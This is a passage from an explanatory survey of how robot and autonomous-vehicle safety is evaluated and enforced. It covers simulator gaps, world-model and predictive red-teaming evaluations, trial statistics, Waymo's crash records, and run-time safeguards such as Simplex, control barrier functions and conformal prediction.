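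A small error in the simulator can reverse a result. Suppose the simulator assumes that the hospital robot brakes at 1 m/s², but the real robot brakes at only 0.8 m/s² with a full load of linen. If a patient steps out 0.65 m ahead, the simulated robot stops with 5 cm to spare and the run scores 0.05, but the real robot hits the patient at about 0.35 m/s.

Engineers measure the gap by running the same scenarios in simulation and on physical robots and comparing the results, as Jones and colleagues did with the kilobots. Sakano and colleagues ran their TurtleBot3 policies on a physical robot, in a smaller arena and at half speed. The retrained policy took a smoother path than the original but turned more often than it had in simulation.

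The answer depends heavily on which measure they use. Take three invented controllers:

| Controller | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 35% |

The average error is large, at 25 percentage points. The correlation still looks good, at 0.84, because a simulator can be consistently too pessimistic without lowering it. A third measure, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), counts only errors in the ranking. For each controller, it takes the largest real difference from any controller that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. Here the simulator swaps B and C, which really differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.07$, where 0 is perfect.

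A developer choosing between versions of a controller mainly needs to rank them correctly, but a safety analyst needs the absolute failure rate, because even the best of three controllers may be too dangerous to use.

### Simulators that learn from video

A conventional simulator needs a model of every object, and soft objects and people are especially hard to model. Making the simulator's images realistic enough for a camera-controlled robot can take months. A *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the cameras will see after a given movement, which avoids this work.

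*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that Google DeepMind built by further training its video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings. The policy receives the current images and chooses the robot's next movements, the world model generates the images that would follow, and the loop repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy that controls a two-armed robot in five tabletop tasks.

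In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the eight versions of the policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also changed the scenes with an image editor and rebuilt the changed scenes on real tables. For the best version, the world model correctly predicted that extra soft toys on the table would matter least, a different background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation with real success was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, though the correlation comes from only four kinds of change. The world model again underestimated success rates. With unfamiliar objects, every version did so badly that the world model had trouble telling them apart.

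The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot moved toward a banana, which had appeared in its training data.

To test safety, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that would be risky to stage. Given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still in the way. They then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. This is good evidence that the world model can find real failures, but they don't report what share of the predicted failures happened on the real robot, or how many real failures the model missed.

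They report that the model has difficulty with contact, particularly with small objects, and that in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Eight seconds is also short, since the hospital robot needs a minute to drive 60 m. Video doesn't record force, so it can't show whether a touch on the hand is light or crushing.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs fewer resources and doesn't simulate the run. They use an image editor to alter camera images from the start of ordinary runs, for example by adding a person or changing the lighting. They then measure how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image lies from those of its training images, and flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the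 ordinary failure rate. Their policies succeeded at about 65% of ordinary grasps, so about 35% of ordinary images are flagged. If a change raises the flagged share to 85%, the predicted success rate is 15%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two policies under 12 changed conditions, with more than 500 trials on a physical arm. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. They consider these errors roughly what one would expect from estimating the success rate with about 20 trials per condition. For a robot that succeeds half the time, an estimate from 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average, so the comparison is fair for the first policy but too favorable to the second.

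The method found an unexpected weakness in one policy, whose success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when the table's height changed by a few centimetres. A person standing close to the table made little difference. The researchers then collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst, and success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

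The method can't handle some changes. The edited images get shadows wrong when the lighting changes, and the views from two cameras may not agree. An object that is heavier but looks the same isn't flagged. Another problem for a safety analysis is that an unfamiliar image isn't the same as a dangerous one. The hospital robot could recognise an ordinary corridor and still drive too fast past the trolley.

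### What a search can establish

A search finds failures in the model it tests. Engineers can replay a failure, find its cause and change the controller. The physical robot may not fail in the same way, but engineers can often check this with one careful trial, using a foam dummy in place of the patient.

Finding no failure proves much less than finding one. Huck and colleagues point out that faulty models can cause false alarms or, more worryingly, hide real hazards. In their own simulation, the virtual worker never left the expected walking path, so no search could have found a hazard that depends on the worker leaving it.

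A search can also miss failures that the simulator contains. In the factory cell, the guided searches missed the planted flaw in 3 of 60 attempts. Engineers can test their own search the same way, by planting known flaws and counting how many it finds. A search that misses half of them is poor evidence of safety. Finding them all is better evidence, but the flaws engineers think to plant may be easier to find than the ones they don't know about.

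## Physical trials and fleet records

In physical trials and fleet records, evaluators count a robot's failures during its ordinary work and estimate how often it will fail in future, whereas a simulator search picks scenarios in which the robot is likely to fail. Counting failures this way doesn't require a simulator or any knowledge of the controller, but it requires enough trials under conditions like those the robot will face later.

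### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the hospital robot makes $n$ deliveries without breaking its safety requirement. If it fails on each delivery with probability $p$, and the deliveries are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out values of $p$ that would make the record less than 5% likely, which leaves

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

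After 300 deliveries without a failure, a robot's failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, it would complete 300 deliveries without one about one time in 20.

For the robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, the example from Rachman and colleagues, clean trials of one movement each support the following claims:

| Clean trials | Failure rate is at most about | Errors at that rate |
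|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days |

A single failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the team would need about 474 trials to support the 1% claim. If each delivery takes a minute, three million deliveries take almost six years of non-stop driving.

It is easy to overestimate how many independent trials a test contains. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries in each of 30 corridors, and whether it fails depends only on the corridor. After the first delivery in each corridor, the other nine add no information, so the team has only 30 independent trials. Even if the robot never fails, the team can claim only that its failure rate is below about 10%.

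### How researchers test learned robots

Tests of learned robot arms are usually far smaller than this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because a person has to reset the scene after each one and large models run slowly. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ten trials of one task give a 95% margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points either way if the robot succeeds about half the time. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes 100 trials.

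Many papers don't report the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that only 70 reported the number of trials behind a success rate. Of the 98 that defined success, no two used the same definition. One paper on grasping required the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. In a third, on turning objects in the hand, the researchers measured the error when the controller predicted that it had finished, so the result depended partly on the controller's own prediction.

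These success rates also measure whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did so safely. A robot may hit somebody's hand and still put the block in the right place, and dropping the block on the table counts as a failure even if it endangers nobody. For a safety analysis, observers would have to record contacts, forces and near misses in every trial, including successful ones.

### When the lighting, objects or wording change

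Researchers often test robustness by changing one thing at a time. *WISE* (2026), for example, raised or lowered the work surface, turned off the workstation lamp, added unfamiliar objects or reworded the instruction. This makes it easier to tell which change caused a failure, but it can't reveal a failure that happens only when two things change at once, such as poor light combined with an unfamiliar object.

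Success usually falls when conditions change, but by very different amounts. *DAM-VLA* (2026) tested two models on a physical arm with new backgrounds, objects and distractions. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) ran over 800 physical trials of seven models, including a policy called ACT. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran each of 80 episodes twice on a simulated household robot, once unchanged and once with a single change.

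| Test | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAM-VLA*, its own model | New backgrounds, objects and distractions | 91.4% | 82.2% |
| *DAM-VLA*, comparison model | The same | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| *VLA-REPLICA*, ACT | Unfamiliar conditions | 18% | 8% |
| *RoboCasa-Shift* | Lighting, third level | 74% | 71% |
| *RoboCasa-Shift* | Camera angle, second level | 74% | 55% |
| *RoboCasa-Shift* | Robot's starting position, first level | 74% | 66% |

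ACT's success rate fell by more than half, from 9 successes in 50 trials to 3 in 40, but with so few successes the difference could easily be chance. The unfamiliar set also covered eight tasks instead of ten.

When the lighting changed in *RoboCasa-Shift*, 18 of the 80 episodes had a different outcome. Ten went from success to failure and 8 from failure to success, so the total fell only from 59 successes to 57. Some of these switches may be due to randomness in the robot's policy. An engineer who saw only the totals would conclude that lighting hardly mattered and would wrongly predict the outcomes of those 18 episodes.

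Changes to the camera position and the robot's starting position also reduced success the most in *JevVLA* (2026), which used 10,030 simulated tasks. Its comparison policy succeeded in 89% of tasks with a changed background, 86% with changed lighting, 80% with changed instructions, 73% with a moved camera and 65% with a different starting position.

The effect also depends on the task. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) lit a physical workspace in blue, red, pink, green and warm white, and every model did notably worse on the two tasks that required picking out particular blocks. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) moved the camera to a position absent from the training data. One policy placed headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 trials, and an improved one did so in 14. The improved policy handled a laptop lid in all 30 trials, probably because a lid is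 large and its hinge guides the movement. By the $3/n$ rule, 30 successes in 30 trials are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%.

### Stopping as soon as the data suffice

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Traditionally, they fix the number of trials in advance and run one statistical test at the end. If the result is inconclusive, they can't just add trials and test again, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If two policies are equally good and a developer tests for a difference at five points during the trials, each time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

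A *sequential test* accounts for these repeated checks from the start. In STEP, a version by Snyder and colleagues, the evaluator chooses an acceptable risk of error and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the test returns "the new policy is better", "the old one is better" or "continue". The result depends only on how many pairs have been run and how many times each policy has succeeded. STEP sets the boundaries between these results so that the total risk of a wrong verdict over the whole series stays within the chosen limit, whatever the true success rates are.

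If, after ten trials each, the new policy has succeeded nine times and the old policy once, the evaluator can probably stop. If the counts are six and five, the evaluator runs more trials, and the result is inconclusive if the evidence is still weak after the maximum number of trials.

Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods, which would cut 50 trials to 34 at best. In one comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to graded scores, which give credit for partial success, so each trial provides more information.

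The verdict is only about which policy is better, so both could still be too dangerous for a hospital. An evaluator can also use STEP to compare one policy in two settings, for example to test whether the hospital robot does worse on wet floors than on dry ones.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but the simulator may be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a method called SureSim. They repeat each real trial in the simulator, with the same object in the same place, and use the average difference to adjust a much larger set of simulated trials. In its simplest form, the estimate is

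$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\text{average of (real} - \text{simulated)}}_{n \text{ paired trials}} + \underbrace{\text{average of simulated}}_{N \text{ further trials}}$$

Suppose a robot scores 0.60 on average in 60 real trials and 0.50 in simulated copies of those trials. The simulator underestimates the score by 0.10. If the robot scores 0.52 on average in 700 further simulated trials, adding 0.10 gives an estimate of 0.62 for its real score.

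The uncertainty has two parts, one for each average:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{real} - \text{simulated})}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(\text{simulated})}{N}$$

More simulation shrinks only the second part. For the first part to be smaller than it would be with real trials alone, the simulator must predict *which* trials go well. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

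Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a physical arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They gave partial credit, for example 0.5 for picking up an object and 1 for also putting it in the right place.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to move a tomato | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, a general model, with four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
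| π0, without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | none |

Removing one starting position eliminated the benefit. π0 did well from the three easier positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. This suggests the method will help least with robots that rarely fail, which are the ones a hospital would want to buy.

Combining physical trials with simulation is also too imprecise for rare accidents. With the tomato policy, 60 paired evaluations and 700 further simulations narrowed the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, or about eight percentage points either way. That is useful for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, but it can't distinguish one injury in a thousand deliveries from one in a million.

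### How far a car must drive

A fleet in service produces far more data than a laboratory. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked whether test-driving could show that autonomous cars are safe. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The zero-failure bound gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse:

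$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one death occurred during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. The 95% margin of error on a random count of $k$ events is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving.

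Driverless Future argues that the benchmark should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. On its figures, the required distance without a fatal crash would be about 290 million miles, so the objection changes little. It also points out that 67 million miles would be enough at 50% confidence, but 50% is a very weak standard for a claim about deaths.

Injury rates are much quicker to measure than death rates. Americans reported about 77 injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, roughly 70 times the death rate, so 4 million miles without an injury would meet the same standard.

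### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
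| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo doesn't claim to have shown a lower death rate. It says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it includes them in the top row. The percentages imply about 3 crashes in that row, where human drivers would have had 58.

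The human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, because it lacks hourly figures for human driving.

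The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, per mile, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The comparison covers 2021 to 2024, and the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

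Companies have to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that only 22% were serious enough to count. Waymo's driverless rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The researchers chose and coded the crashes independently of Waymo but used its mileage figures.

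Results varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers injury crashes over a longer period. A company could make the same cars look much better or worse by reporting only one of these measures.

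### Criticisms of the comparison

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) lists several objections, including that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year. This objection is weak for the injury figures, because their uncertainty depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller fleet has had, and Waymo's fleet has had about 180 with injuries. The objection is reasonable for deaths and rare disasters.

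Another objection is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo's figures by crash type count against this explanation. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, but Waymo's largest reductions are in other types of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

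The average driver is still a low standard for some purposes, because the average includes drunk and exhausted people. Doing better than average doesn't show that a car drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo uses an attentive driver as a standard in other research, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

According to Infobae, Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, thinks safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. The school-bus and power-cut incidents support him on this point, since few of them counted as crashes.

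### Does a good record mean the robot is safe?

Some people define safety as a low measured rate of harm. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said after the IIHS study that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect autonomous cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers. A pedestrian's injury is no less serious when it results from a familiar human mistake.

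Others reply that a rate doesn't help predict what a robot will do in the next unfamiliar situation. Sinha and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the dangers a versatile robot may face. If so, the robot's record probably leaves some of them out and can't show how it would respond to those.

The disagreement is easier to see in a formula. A measured failure rate is an average over situations:

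$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_i f_i\, q_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often situation $i$ occurs and $q_i$ is the probability that the robot fails in it. The total can be low even if the robot always fails ($q_i = 1$) in a situation that comes up once in a million trips. Every robot in the fleet runs the same software, so they would all fail in that situation.

Defenders of the rate can answer that it already includes unfamiliar situations. In 271 million miles, Waymo's cars must have met thousands of situations nobody planned for, and any resulting crashes are in the count. A record can also be used to estimate how often new kinds of situation will occur. Under the *Good–Turing estimate*, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of situations so far. If the hospital robot has logged 100,000 encounters and 50 were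 the only one of their kind, about 1 encounter in 2,000 will be of a new kind. Even if the robot failed in all of these, that would add no more than about 1 failure per 2,000 encounters.

A crash rate from fleet records is useful for predicting frequent harms that happen one at a time, as long as conditions stay the same. It is much weaker for an event that affects the whole fleet at once. A city-wide power cut may be a single entry in the log, but it can stop hundreds of cars, and the usual confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently. The rate also doesn't help a ward manager who wants to know what the robot does when a patient faints in front of it. If the log contains no fainting patients, somebody has to examine the controller or stage the event with a dummy.

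### Why records go out of date

A software update can change any $q_i$, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed, so strictly the count of clean miles restarts at zero with each release. Waymo pools data from all its releases because splitting it would leave too few crashes per release, and says it assesses each release separately before deploying it. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's benefit so far, but years of good results can make a recent deterioration hard to see.

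By Waymo's count, its fleet's total mileage rose from 220 million in March 2026 to 271 million in June, or nearly 4 million miles a week. A new software release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it causes no more of them than human drivers do, which would take nearly four weeks at that rate. Showing that it is no worse than Waymo's own earlier record would take about 270 million miles without such a crash, or 16 months, and the company will almost certainly have replaced the software by then.

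Moving a robot to a new place changes the $f_i$, even if its software stays the same. Suppose the hospital robot fails on 1 in 100 occasions when a patient steps out from behind a trolley. In a quiet ward where this happens on 1 delivery in 1,000, the robot fails once in 100,000 deliveries. In a crowded ward where it happens on 1 delivery in 50, the same robot fails 20 times as often.

Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow, so it provides little evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. Analysts also caution that the cars use only roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). IIHS limits its findings to the vehicles it studied and warns that reading crash descriptions by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

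Conditions can also change in a place where the robot already works. Nurses who have seen it stop for them a hundred times may begin to step in front of it without looking. The robot completed its first month of deliveries without incident while people kept their distance, so the hospital has to keep recording incidents after people begin to walk closer to it.

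## Run-time limits that reduce what must be predicted

Months of deliveries without incident can be a poor guide to the next one after a software update or when the ward gets busier. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by adding a second, much simpler component, such as a ModelPlex monitor, that checks each command before it reaches the motors and can override the controller. If that component works, the robot stays within its limits whatever the controller does, so analysts can show that the limits hold without predicting the controller's behavior. They still have to predict how the brakes and sensors will perform and how fast nearby people will move, but these are easier to measure than the behavior of a network with billions of parameters.

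### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, *Simplex*, in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine without risking an accident. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which does the useful work and which nobody has to verify
- a simple fallback, which only has to keep the machine safe
- a switching rule, which determines which of the two commands the motors.

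In the hospital robot, a large neural network could do the driving, and the fallback could be "brake at 1 m/s²". Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the robot out of the unsafe set forever. The switching rule is then

$$u_t = \begin{cases} \pi(o_t, m_t) & \text{if every possible next state is in } R \\ \text{fallback command} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the robot starts in $R$. If the network's command passes the check, the next state is also in $R$. If the command fails the check, the fallback takes over from a state in which it still works and keeps the robot in $R$. The robot therefore stays in $R$ however the network chooses its commands.

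The argument fails if the switch to the fallback comes too late. Under the rule "brake if anyone is within 1 m", a robot travelling at full speed will still be moving at about 0.68 m/s when it meets a person walking towards it. The fault is in the rule, not the fallback or the network, because a robot at full speed with a person 1 m ahead is already outside $R$.

The complex controller can still make the robot brake constantly by repeatedly proposing unsafe commands. If the controller shares a processor with the switching rule, a heavy calculation could also delay the check, so engineers have good reason to run the two on separate hardware.

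### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories apply the same idea to robots that work without a fence. A monitor measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the robot if that distance falls below a minimum. An international specification for such robots, ISO/TS 15066, gives a formula for the minimum:

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $T_r$ the time before the brakes act, $T_s$ the braking time and $B$ the braking distance. $C$ is how far a body part can reach past the point where the sensor detects the person, and $Z$ covers errors in the measured positions. The table shows the result for the hospital robot at full speed, with assumed values for $C$ and $Z$.

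| Contribution | Distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Person walks during reaction and braking (1.5 × 1.1) | 1.65 |
| Robot drives on before the brakes act (1 × 0.1) | 0.10 |
| Robot brakes | 0.50 |
| Outstretched arm | 0.80 |
| Measurement error | 0.05 |
| Total | 3.10 |

The first three rows add up to 2.25 m. That figure treats the person as a point, but a laser at shin height measures the distance to their legs, so a visitor who reaches out can touch the robot while it is still moving.

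The robot doesn't have to stop at 3.10 m, because the minimum falls with speed. At a steady 0.2 m/s it is 1.34 m.

### Control barrier functions

A rule that either allows everything or brakes fully makes for a jerky ride. A *control barrier function* intervenes gradually. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive throughout a set of safe states, and the robot may only use commands for which

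$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where engineers choose the positive number $\alpha$. The margin $h$ may shrink, but the less of it there is, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never falls below zero.

For a robot driving at speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $g$, with braking power $b$, a suitable function is the gap minus the stopping distance, $h = g - v^2/2b$. If the robot accelerates at $a$, then $h$ changes at the rate $-v - va/b$. Putting this into the condition and solving for $a$ gives

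$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $v = 1$ m/s, $b = 1$ m/s² and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the limits are:

| Gap (m) | $h$ (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

In each cycle, a filter picks the allowed acceleration closest to the one the controller requested. At 2.5 m the filter allows any acceleration the controller requests. At 1.5 m the robot may hold its speed but not increase it, and at 1 m the filter makes it brake at half power. Full braking is necessary only at 0.5 m, and the brakes can deliver it. A larger $\alpha$ would make the filter step in later and brake harder. Since the computer acts only every 0.1 s, a real design also needs a margin of about 10 cm.

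The set must be control-invariant, so $h$ cannot simply be the gap $g$. Control invariance is enough for safety when the filter is used, because the filter finds a safe command in each cycle and enforces it.

For an arm with six or seven joints, engineers may need a learned certificate to serve as $h$.

### Verifying each motion before it starts

Pereira and Althoff, in *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets*, describe a method from Munich that checks the particular motion a robot arm is about to make. They divide time into short steps. During each step, a safety program prepares the next one:

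1. It takes the planned motion for the next step and adds a complete stop at the end.
2. It calculates every position the arm could occupy during this combined motion, allowing for errors in the model, and every position a person could reach in the same time.
3. It checks that the two regions stay apart until the arm is stationary, and that the joints and motors stay within their limits.
4. If the check succeeds, the arm makes the motion and the program stores the new stop. If the check fails, the arm carries out the stop that the program verified one step earlier.

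The arm therefore always has a verified stop available. This holds even when a calculation takes too long, because the program treats a late answer as a failed check.

The hospital robot could use the same method. Suppose it is driving at 0.5 m/s, a person is 1.2 m away, and we ignore the allowance for arms. Holding its speed for one more cycle and then braking requires a gap of 1.08 m, so the program accepts that command. Speeding up for one cycle requires 1.29 m, so the program rejects it.

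Pereira and Althoff simulated a six-jointed factory arm with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. They assumed that a person could then approach at 2.0 m/s, a speed they took from an ISO standard. (At that speed, the hospital robot's minimum distance rises from 3.10 to 3.65 m.) The arm attempted 16 movements under four versions of the method:

| Length of step | Choices open to the arm | Movements completed | Extra time | Average calculation |
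|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Continue or stop | 11 | 64% | 400 ms |
| 100 ms | Also slow down and speed up again | 14 | 26% | 530 ms |
| 80 ms | Continue or stop | 12 | 58% | 373 ms |
| 80 ms | Also slow down and speed up again | 16 | 22% | 501 ms |

The extra time counts only movements the arm completed under all four versions. Letting the arm slow down as well as stop helped far more than shortening the step, although it lengthened the calculation. Every version was too slow for a real robot because the calculations took four to six times as long as the steps. The researchers expected parallel processing and better code to make the calculations fast enough.

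The simulation is a fair test of how much the method delays the arm, but a weak one of its safety. At each step, the simulator placed the arm at random within the region the program had calculated, so the test could not detect a region that was too small. The simulator also left out friction and assumed very small errors in the model. Anyone using the method on a physical arm would have to measure those errors first.

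### The Bristol Safety Protection System

A hazard analysis covers more than distance. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) turned a wider set of requirements into a layer of software rules between the controller and the motors, called the *Safety Protection System*. Each rule checks conditions such as "there is a table directly ahead" and then allows, slows or stops particular movements. Driving forwards and backwards count as separate movements, so the robot can still back away from something it is not allowed to approach. If two rules restrict the same movement, the stricter one applies.

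The researchers tried the system on a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled robot with a gripper, which had to collect parts and sort them onto conveyor belts. Their hazard analysis had produced 22 rules. Five slow the robot, 14 stop some or all of its movements, and three abort the task, for example when there is a fire. After 72 seconds, while the robot stood at a table, they injected a faulty command to drive forwards. The safety layer blocked the command, and the robot did not hit the table.

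That test checked one command against one rule that was already active, and Woodman and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the result. It shows that the layer can block a faulty controller, which is the central claim of the Simplex argument, but it provides no evidence about hazards that nobody wrote a rule for.

They also injected faults into a distance sensor. The system gives each measurement a confidence score,

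$$\text{confidence} = 2r - \frac{\sigma}{n}$$

where $r$ is the confidence that the rule requires and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the last $n$ readings. Two false readings in quick succession increased the spread, which pushed the score below the required 0.7 and stopped the robot. When the sensor failed completely, it returned an error code and the robot also stopped.

But a laser that freezes on one scan, like the one in the hospital robot's hazard analysis, returns identical readings. Their standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives them the highest possible confidence.

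Even short rules can be wrong. The researchers explain that the robot should stop if an obstacle is closer than 200 mm *or* the confidence is below 0.7. The rule printed in their article stops it only if the obstacle is closer than 200 mm *and* the confidence is at least 0.7, so the robot would drive on after a doubtful reading. Their rule for keeping a distance from people multiplies the stopping time by the robot's speed and adds a fixed minimum. For the hospital robot the product is 1.1 m, so the fixed minimum would have to cover the other 1.15 m needed to allow for the person's walking. A safety component needs its own proof or careful testing, which its small size makes feasible.

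The layer also takes time to react. On average, 218 milliseconds passed between a person appearing in front of the robot and the rule restricting its movement. The PeopleBot was limited to 0.15 m/s, so it could move only 33 mm in that time. With the same delay, the hospital robot would need a gap of 2.55 m instead of 2.25 m. An average delay isn't enough for a guarantee. The researchers put the delay at under half a second, and a full half second would require a gap of 3.25 m.

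### Conformal prediction

All of these limits rely on measured quantities such as distance and speed. A robot that steers by camera may have only a neural network's estimates of them. *Conformal prediction* uses the network's past errors to bound its next error.

Suppose a camera network estimates the distance to the nearest person. Engineers test it on 99 scenes with known distances and rank the errors from smallest to largest. The 95th error is 0.3 m. If the next scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than 0.3 m is at least 95%. The robot can allow for this error by braking at 2.55 m instead of 2.25 m. In general, for $n$ past errors and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the bound is the error in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ of the ranking.

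This method works for any network, regardless of its internal workings, though a bad network gets a wide bound. The 95% is an average over scenes, so the 5% where the bound fails could include everyone in a wheelchair. The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot moves to a ward that doesn't resemble the test scenes.

### Predicting failure from images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used the method in a failure detector for robots that steer by camera. From the last few images, the detector estimates the chance that the robot will be in a safe state a given number of frames later. They tested it on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balancing on a cart, and small physical cars that had to stay in their lane. Some of their detectors predict safety directly from the images, while others first forecast what will happen and then check whether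 the forecast is safe.

The table shows how often their eight detectors called a situation safe when it was going to be unsafe.

| System | Short warning | Medium warning | Long warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (60, 120, 180 frames) | 17–29% | 24–39% | 34–54% |
| Pole on a cart (10, 20, 30 frames) | 3–15% | 17–34% | 28–46% |
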